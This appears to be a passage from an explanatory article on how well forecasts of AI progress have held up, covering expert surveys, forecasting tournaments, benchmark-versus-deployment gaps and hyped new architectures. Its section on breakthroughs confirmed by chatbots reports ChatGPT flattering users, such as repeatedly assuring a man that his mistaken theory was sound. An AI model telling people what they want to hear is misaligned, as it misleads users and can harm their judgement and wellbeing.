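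Another survey, from late 2019, found a similar mismatch. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all or almost all human tasks by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, though the change could be random. But forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier.

By January 2026, AI Impacts had posted a reanalysis of the 2023 answers but no newer survey. The latest large survey of this kind therefore predates reasoning models, and its forecasts probably no longer match what researchers believe.

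### The same event with two dates

In all three surveys, researchers expected full automation of occupations more than 60 years after high-level machine intelligence. The gap was 69 years in 2023, about five times as large as the shift that followed ChatGPT. High-level machine intelligence would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so it could presumably do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation should therefore arrive no later.

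AI Impacts does not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents were asked to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have been thinking about when automation would be adopted, although they were told in both questions to consider only what was feasible. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science.

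A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both versions. In 2023, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for the group that named years and 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight. The first group alone would have given 2040 and the second 2057, and nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts.

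The surveys still have some value, but these effects show that many respondents had no firm date in mind and worked one out when asked. A ten-year difference between two surveys may therefore come from differences in the questionnaires. A correct date would also prove less, because if high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2047, the same researchers will have been right on one question and about 70 years wrong on the other.

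### The surveys' milestones

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do narrower tasks, and some of the predicted dates have passed. In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for these tasks. He judged that ten tasks had been done by then, compared with the nine the researchers had expected. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if all their predicted times had been one and a half times as long, or shorter by the same factor. This suggests that the 2016 respondents had little bias towards predicting tasks too early or too late.

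Levermore's scoring came too early to catch the largest errors. The table sets some of the dates against later events.

| Survey | Milestone | 50% chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Beat the best people at new levels of the game *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Missed. People still won that year's contest against programs |
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop's staff | 2022 | Missed |
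| 2016 | Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About three years early. GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam in 2023 |
| 2016 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | About 25 years early. A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90 |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | About 24 years early. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026 |
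| 2023 | Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not yet due |

OpenAI and DeepSeek reported their own models' results, and the laundry milestone was judged from public demonstrations, not a formal test. The table also exaggerates the errors because it omits many duller milestones that came roughly on time. But the biggest misses are all in mathematics, where respondents expected progress to take longer than it did. Respondents in 2023 already knew about GPT-4 and still expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top journals. That milestone requires AI to do so routinely and to choose the theorems itself, so one famous proof is not enough to meet it.

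### The 2022 tournament

The AI Impacts surveys included only AI researchers, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought experts and superforecasters together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, had 169 participants forecast nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results.

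| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. The superforecasters had given the event a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups did very badly, but the experts had given the event almost four times the probability, so the result favours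 their view of AI over the superforecasters'.

Scoring the other three rows in the same way would be unfair. They are best read as the chance each group gave to a result at least as good as the one that occurred. Even a perfect forecaster would give this 50% on average, because half of all results fall above the middle of an accurate forecast. The 7.2% figure means that the superforecasters gave a 7.2% chance to an MMLU score at least as high as the actual one. One such surprise is unremarkable, but four in the same direction are more worrying, though they may all stem from underestimating how fast language models would improve.

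The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it did. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from general pessimism about technology.

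Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. The questions favored these rules, because many concerned rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules' success therefore does not show that a trend line drawn in 2022 would have predicted the olympiad result.

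The Institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust. If the best forecasters had all given low odds of human extinction, for example, that would have been a reason to believe them. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, many of them easy, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation.

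A smaller exercise produced a similar result for AI timelines. At the start of 2025, people interested in AI forecast that year's developments in the field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that those who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because they disagree about what high scores will lead to.

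### Metaculus and the prediction markets

Most of the AI surprises in the 2022 tournament came from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had commissioned an earlier tournament, with cash prizes, from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. That tournament asked about other signs of progress as well as benchmarks. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

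The forecasts showed no bias overall, but when Prieto separated them by subject, he found errors in opposite directions that had cancelled out. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of new AI papers grew more slowly. Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, also fell slightly short of the forecasts, though this could be chance. Forecasts that were too high were usually much too high.

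Some of these overestimates are weak evidence about AI. Several questions were about a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends on conference deadlines. Most questions also closed before ChatGPT had much effect on business.

On about 70% of the questions, the combined forecast did better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range. This shows skill, but less than Metaculus users showed on other subjects. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the site's own review, covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones and calls the forecasts clear and useful, though not perfect. Prieto summarises the review as finding that the forecasts were well above chance but below the site's average.

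The largest test of collective forecasts, *The knowability of the future*, appeared in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026. A group led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University analysed about a million forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a 70% chance. Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated.

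NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the match between forecasts and outcomes was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, the forecasts improved mainly because traders became better at telling which events would happen. But the platforms overestimated the chance of events involving technology, war and international relations, and underestimated the chance of election events.

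The study covers twelve fields and reports no separate result for AI, so technology is the nearest guide. The technology finding seems to contradict the 2022 tournament, in which participants underestimated AI, but the two probably used different kinds of questions. Market questions are more likely to be about whether a company will launch a product by a certain date, which requires many people to finish their work on time, than about the highest score on a test. Most of the contracts also covered short periods compared with timelines for general AI, so their good calibration may not carry over to those timelines.

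### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to build a longer record. LEAP regularly surveys several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with about 60 superforecasters and over 1,000 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

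In spring 2026, the panel gave its first dates for general AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the strict definition used, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as the human labour. General AI as this report defines it could arrive well before such a system.

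The date of 2050 also carries a condition. The Institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it happened at all. Multiplying the answers gives the chance without the condition:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
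| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. A newspaper report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would present a 40% chance as 50%.

The panel's short-term forecasts are easier to check. One question was about METR's time horizon, measured here as the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was more than four-fifths of the increase the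 median expert had forecast by the end of the year.

The experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, a rate at which the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Experts either foresaw a sharp slowdown starting in 2027 or extended the trend for one question and not the other. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to the trend.

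In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them, so the field had gained only two. The percentages make that gain look larger than it was, though the forecast was still years too late.

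### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked experts, in August and September 2025, how likely AI was to solve or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert's answers in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI.

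The first two numbers are close to what someone would get by ignoring AI. One solution in 25 years suggests a 4% chance per year. From September 2025, that rate gives a probability of about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Many sceptics on the panel argued from this record, taking an outside view based on mathematicians' past results. This approach failed because the reference class contained no cases in which machines did much of the work.

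Other sceptics had better reasons than the outcome suggests. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Some panelists gave low probabilities because they thought this rule would make the committee very unlikely to act by 2027 or 2030, however capable the AI was. The optimists were not entirely right either. Many relied on a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids.

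Experts disagreed too widely for the median to summarize their views well. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. One mathematician argued that an olympiad problem takes a gifted pupil an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others thought that language models could apply known methods but would never produce the new concepts such a proof needs. The proof is strong evidence against that second argument. The mathematician described the gap fairly but did not address how long AI would take to cross it.

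### A scenario question and its correction

LEAP's most quoted early result came from a badly reported question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The Institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer, a 23% chance.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that even the survey's slow scenario assumed a great deal. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no option that matched their view, and might have raised their estimates because the lowest option was so high. A survey author replied that panelists only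 had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The other criticism was that the number was a predicted vote share, not a probability. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A panelist who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and one who is only 51% sure of it would both answer 30%. Similarly, a poll that gives a candidate 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The Institute accepted the criticism after another critic, who writes as titotal, helped to make the case. By early December it had reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

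That correction was needed, and it came quickly. The critic's complaint about the slow scenario has held up less well. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems even in 2030, but in mathematics AI had already passed that level by the end of 2026. The critic's view on robots was better supported, since Metaculus users in late 2025 did not expect household robots with comparable skills until 2032.

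### Why benchmarks came early and practical use came late

The best-known failed forecast of the past decade was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, said that people should stop training them because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. Software has matched specialists at spotting certain diseases, and American regulators have approved hundreds of such programs. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology and struggled to fill vacancies. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

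Forecasts of self-driving cars went wrong in the same way. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla cars would be working as driverless taxis the following year. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had about 2,500 cars in late 2025. Tesla began a service in 2025 with a handful of cars and an employee in each.

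AI can master a benchmark more easily than a job because developers can run the test thousands of times at little cost and train models on similar problems, and because mistakes harm nobody. A benchmark milestone also requires only one system to do well once, whereas a forecast about a profession comes true only when thousands of organisations have bought the system, learned to rely on it and changed how they work.

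Everyday use also requires far more reliability than a demonstration. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles, and engineers cut the rate to a tenth every two years. After two years it makes one every 100 miles, which is good enough for an impressive video. At that pace, it needs another eight years to reach one in a million miles. Someone who assumed from the video that the work was nearly finished would be committing the first-step fallacy. Proving the system safe takes time as well. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers.

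Most jobs also include work beyond the task that AI has learned. A study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. If software did all of that reading, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 56%, and doctors tend to order more scans when scans are cheaper and faster.

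Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks partly because scores don't rise in a straight line. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly double every four months. Its score rises from about 1% to 10% in the first year, 47% in the second and 88% in the third. A forecaster who sees the score reach 10% and adds another nine points will predict 19% and be wrong by 28 points, even though the underlying trend hasn't changed. New training methods and much larger budgets added to the surprise.

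The contrast between tests and jobs is partly a selection effect. The forecasts that were too late for benchmarks come from surveys and tournaments that recorded everyone's answers. The forecasts that were too early for radiology and driving come from famous individuals, one of whom had a commercial interest in selling cars, and people remember them because they failed. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave a date of 2027 for driving a truck, which was more cautious and closer to correct.

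Better evidence comes from cases where the same people forecast both kinds of event. In Prieto's scoring, Metaculus users underestimated benchmark results and overestimated most of the other measures. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, which also depends on building and paying for equipment. The forecasts for 2025 do not fit this pattern. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, overestimated how much the public would care about AI, and underestimated AI companies' revenue growth.

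Revenue, a measure of practical use, grew faster than expected. Chatbots and programming assistants need no new machinery or licence, and their users can check the output and discard what is wrong, whereas a driverless taxi has no user to catch its mistakes. In LEAP's 2025 forecasts, which cannot yet be checked, the median expert expected driverless taxis to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

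## 2023–2026: new architectures announced as routes to general AI

Forecasts of general AI differ partly because people disagree about whether today's methods can reach it. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI. The heads of the leading companies sounded far more hopeful. Barfield reported in *Startups and academics clash* (2025) that Sam Altman of OpenAI had just written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields "could come as early as 2026". Because he said only that it "could", his forecast can't be scored as right or wrong.

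The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and about a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 answers. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, and some respondents may have counted reasoning models, which were only a few months old, as a new approach.

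Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the 2014 study of famous AI predictions, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. This selection effect skews opinion towards optimism among company staff and towards doubt among academics. Both groups also have money and careers at stake. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt said that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". University researchers can't afford to compete on scale, so they have reason to hope that progress depends on a missing idea.

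### The case for a missing ingredient

The AAAI panel listed several things that language models did badly, including long-term planning, learning continuously, remembering particular events and reasoning about causes, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Three possible missing ingredients have attracted the most attention since.

The first is a world model, a part of an AI system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, argues that a system trained to predict words learns the structure of language without gaining a firm understanding of the physical world. He accepts that language models write useful code but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann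 LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it, but language models could answer a question about this within about a year. His argument is stronger for robots, which have to control their movements as well as describe them.

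Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before release, so the model can use what a customer tells it during a conversation but doesn't permanently learn from it. Somebody has to write down a correction that an employee could simply remember, and supply it to the model again each time.

Data efficiency is the easiest of the three to measure. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. Companies now also pay doctors, lawyers and other experts to write problems and worked solutions for their models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s, with experts supplying examples instead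 of rules. Millidge moved his timeline slightly later because he thinks a true general AI should not need so much help. Patel argues that robots are also held back by their learning method rather than their hardware, since a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control with little practice.

Events since the survey have weakened some of the doubts. Nearly 62% of respondents thought that a system would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit logic and rules, to reach human-level reasoning. A few months later, language models reached gold level at the mathematical olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, with no symbolic solver. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of François Chollet's abstract puzzles, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9% in 2025, but *ARC-AGI and Small Models* puts the best language models at 70–80%. These results show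 that language models overcame several supposed barriers without a new architecture, but not that scaling was enough, because developers also changed their training methods.

### The case against waiting for one

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that general AI could be near even if an ingredient is still missing. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If T years have passed since the last big advance, the chance that the next one takes more than another t years is T / (T + t). When he wrote the post, T was nine years counting from the transformer, or sixteen counting from what he considers the start of modern deep learning.

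| Size of the advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander gives the first two columns of dates. He points out that people who expect language models to become general AI think it will take about three to five years too, so someone who believes in a missing ingredient should still take an early date seriously. The last column, which follows from the same formula, is less alarming because it shows a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than the formula implies because far more people now work on AI.

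The rule is crude. In 2009 the last landmark on Alexander's list was 42 years old, so the rule would have given a 2% chance of another within a year, but his list dates deep learning to 2010. The rule also assumes that one more advance will be enough. Still, it is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that general AI won't arrive in their lifetime just because language models can't lead to it.

Alexander also expects laboratories to look seriously for a new approach only when scaling stops working. They would then try the existing proposals, choose one that works and train it with the computing power they have built up. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because it had to be scaled up, and he thinks a successor could avoid most of that delay.

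Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten agree with Steven Byrnes that nobody can turn a language model into a true continual learner by adding more training at the end. If so, laboratories might have to start again with a different design. Another commenter suggests that laboratories have little reason to try continual learning yet, because they release new models every few months and a company that had let its own copy learn on the job would lose those lessons at each upgrade. A third notes that continual learning is of little use if it is slow. A system that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person learns in 5 to 10.

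### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, announced an architecture that seemed to solve the problem of data efficiency. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network (HRM) with only 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle. The researchers called HRM "a transformative advancement toward universal computation", and posts about it on X drew over four million views.

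An ordinary transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before it gives an answer. Language models get round this by writing out intermediate steps, which Wang and colleagues call a crutch. HRM instead repeats its calculations internally, using two small networks that they compare to fast and slow processes in the brain:

1. The fast network updates its state several times, using the puzzle and the slow network's current state: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x).
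2. The slow network updates once, using the fast network's result: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).
3. The fast network starts again with the new slow state. After a set number of these cycles, the model produces an answer.
4. An outer loop feeds both states back in and repeats the whole process up to 16 times, so that the model can improve its answer.

In a Sudoku, the slow network is supposed to keep track of the overall approach while the fast one works out what follows from placing particular digits. Each pass through steps 1 to 3 used six updates, each running through four layers, for a total of 24. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 384 layers, although the model stores only eight.

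Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a mouse's brain, using a measure of how many independent directions activity varies in. The measure is 1 if all the activity varies in one direction and 3 if it varies equally in three. HRM's slow network scored about 90 and its fast one 30, a ratio of 3, while the ratio in the mouse cortex was about 2.25. In an untrained copy of HRM, the two networks showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that the resemblance helps the model solve puzzles.

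HRM's headline result was 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. However, HRM's score was for public puzzles, while o3-mini-high's came from a leaderboard based on hidden ones. The claim of "nearly perfect" Sudoku performance appears to come from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles, because HRM solved 55% when trained on 1,000.

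### What produced the score

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested HRM and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-1, which is impressive for such a small model but slightly below o3-mini-high. It scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. The team then ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time to see how much each part matters.

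| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the fast and slow networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Allow two passes of the outer loop instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on examples from the 400 test tasks, leaving out 560 other tasks | Falls from 41% to 31% |
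| Make 30 altered copies of each task (rotated, recoloured and so on) instead of 1,000 | Falls by about 4 points |

The two-speed design that gave the model its name contributed little. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, which Wang and colleagues had said much less about, and which helped mainly during training. A model trained with 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass at test time.

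The fourth row matters most for general AI. Each ARC task comes with a few solved examples, and HRM trained on the examples from the tasks it was later tested on. This was legitimate because the training data did not include the answers it had to produce. But HRM learned each task separately under an identification number, so unlike a person, it could not attempt a new task without more training.

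Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal then built a simpler version of HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two layers and at most 7 million parameters. In *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), she argues that the biological explanation had made it hard to tell which parts of HRM helped and why. She describes the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as working notes, so one small network can revise first the notes and then the answer.

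| Test | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |
| Hard Sudokus | 55% | 87% |
| Hard mazes | 75% | 85% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations partly support the idea of repeated calculation. HRM saved memory by training on only the last two of the six updates in each pass. When she trained TRM through a full round of updates instead, its Sudoku score rose from 56.5% to 87.4%. Using two separate networks lowered the score to 82.4%. Repetition was therefore valuable but the hierarchy was not, which would have been hard to tell from HRM's original score alone.

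TRM won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC contest, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but it shares HRM's main weakness. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) finds that its accuracy falls to zero without the right identification number, and that about 11 points of its score come from voting over many altered copies of each puzzle. TRM also needs more computation than its size suggests. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training took more than 48 hours on four high-end graphics processors, well over the contest's limit. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the model can need a lot of computation despite having few parameters because it uses them repeatedly.

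In November 2025, three months after the ablations appeared, Sapient co-founder William Chen still said of HRM, "It's not guessing. It's thinking." Roytburg (2025) reports in *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk* that Chen expects general AI, defined as a machine that matches or surpasses people at any cognitive task, within the next decade and hopes Sapient will build it first. His forecast could still come true, but HRM's puzzle scores provide little support for it. ARC Prize concluded more modestly from the year's entries that repeated refinement can make very small networks surprisingly good at particular tasks.

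### Claims that were harder to test

Sapient published its code, so outsiders could find out within weeks what its model did. Other companies made bolder claims and released less for outsiders to examine.

| Company | Claim | What outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|
| VERSES, December 2023 | A path to general AI that should lead OpenAI to help it | Nothing at first, then code for a game-playing system in 2025 |
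| Integral AI, December 2025 | The first "AGI-capable model" | No benchmark results or model at the announcement |
| Prothean Systems | A perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 and a system beyond AGI | A web demonstration and some public code |

VERSES, an American company whose chief scientist was the neuroscientist Karl Friston, published an open letter in the *New York Times* asking OpenAI to stop competing with it and start helping it. VERSES cited OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI commits to doing this under certain conditions. VERSES works on active inference, in which a program keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions partly to reduce its uncertainty. The company announced an internal breakthrough in the letter but gave no results that OpenAI could use to judge whether those conditions were met.

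A year later VERSES reported that its software won all 100 of its games of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, while OpenAI's o1-preview won 71. Mastermind is a poor test of general intelligence, because the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a method in the 1970s that always solves the standard game within five guesses. VERSES's 2025 paper on AXIOM was much more useful. It described a system that learned simple video games from about 10,000 steps of play, and other researchers could run the code. AXIOM advances data efficiency, but it falls far short of what the letter implied.

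Integral AI, a Tokyo start-up founded by the former Google researcher Jad Tarifi, used its own definition of general AI. A model had to learn new skills without existing data or human help, do so safely and reliably, and use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. These are sensible research goals, but a robot could meet all three on a few household skills and still be unable to do most intellectual work. The company said that robots had learned new skills in its trials, but outsiders could not check this claim.

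The company Prothean said that its system had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in 0.887 seconds. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer known for testing databases, pointed out on his blog, Aphyr, that the benchmark has 120 public evaluation tasks, not 400, and that Prothean's link to the tasks did not work. The demonstration supposedly ran without servers, but typing a question into it sent two queries to Wikipedia and ten messages to an online database.

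Kingsbury also read the code and found that a feature described as connecting two concepts by meaning only counted their letters and picked words from a fixed list, so "cat" and "dog" got the same result as "war" and "tea". To calculate its "transcendence score", Prothean averaged four measures of quality, multiplied the average by 1.618 and kept only the part after the decimal point. An average of 0.61 therefore gives a score of 0.99, while 0.62 gives 0.003 and a perfect 1 gives 0.62.

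### Breakthroughs that a chatbot confirms

Kingsbury concluded from the writing style and code history that language models had produced much of Prothean's work. He warned that people who spend a lot of time with chatbots, including experts, can become convinced that they have made a scientific breakthrough, often in AI. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot too flattering.

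In August 2025, the *New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto who had spent 300 hours over three weeks discussing a new mathematical theory with ChatGPT. He came to believe that the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet, and he wrote to warn government agencies. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He stopped believing this after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was real as close to zero. The next month, CNN reported on a man in New York State who had spent nearly $1,000 on a computer to house what he thought was a conscious AI. He recognised his own situation when he read about Brooks.

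If a chatbot praises nearly every idea, its praise is weak evidence that an idea is sound. Suppose that one in 1,000 such ideas is sound, and that a chatbot praises 99% of sound ideas and 95% of unsound ones. Its praise raises the chance that an idea is sound from 0.1% to 0.104%. Asking it 50 times in the same conversation adds almost no evidence, because the answers are not independent. Language models now help people make real discoveries, so a chatbot's involvement doesn't show that a claim is false. But the claim needs a check that conversation can't influence, such as a set of hidden puzzles or a program that verifies each step of a proof.

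### Start-ups that put research first

Investors have given some researchers enough money to spend years looking for a missing ingredient of general AI. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its first round in 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before it had a product or a research result of its own. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would begin with fundamental research and, unlike an ordinary AI start-up, could not release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

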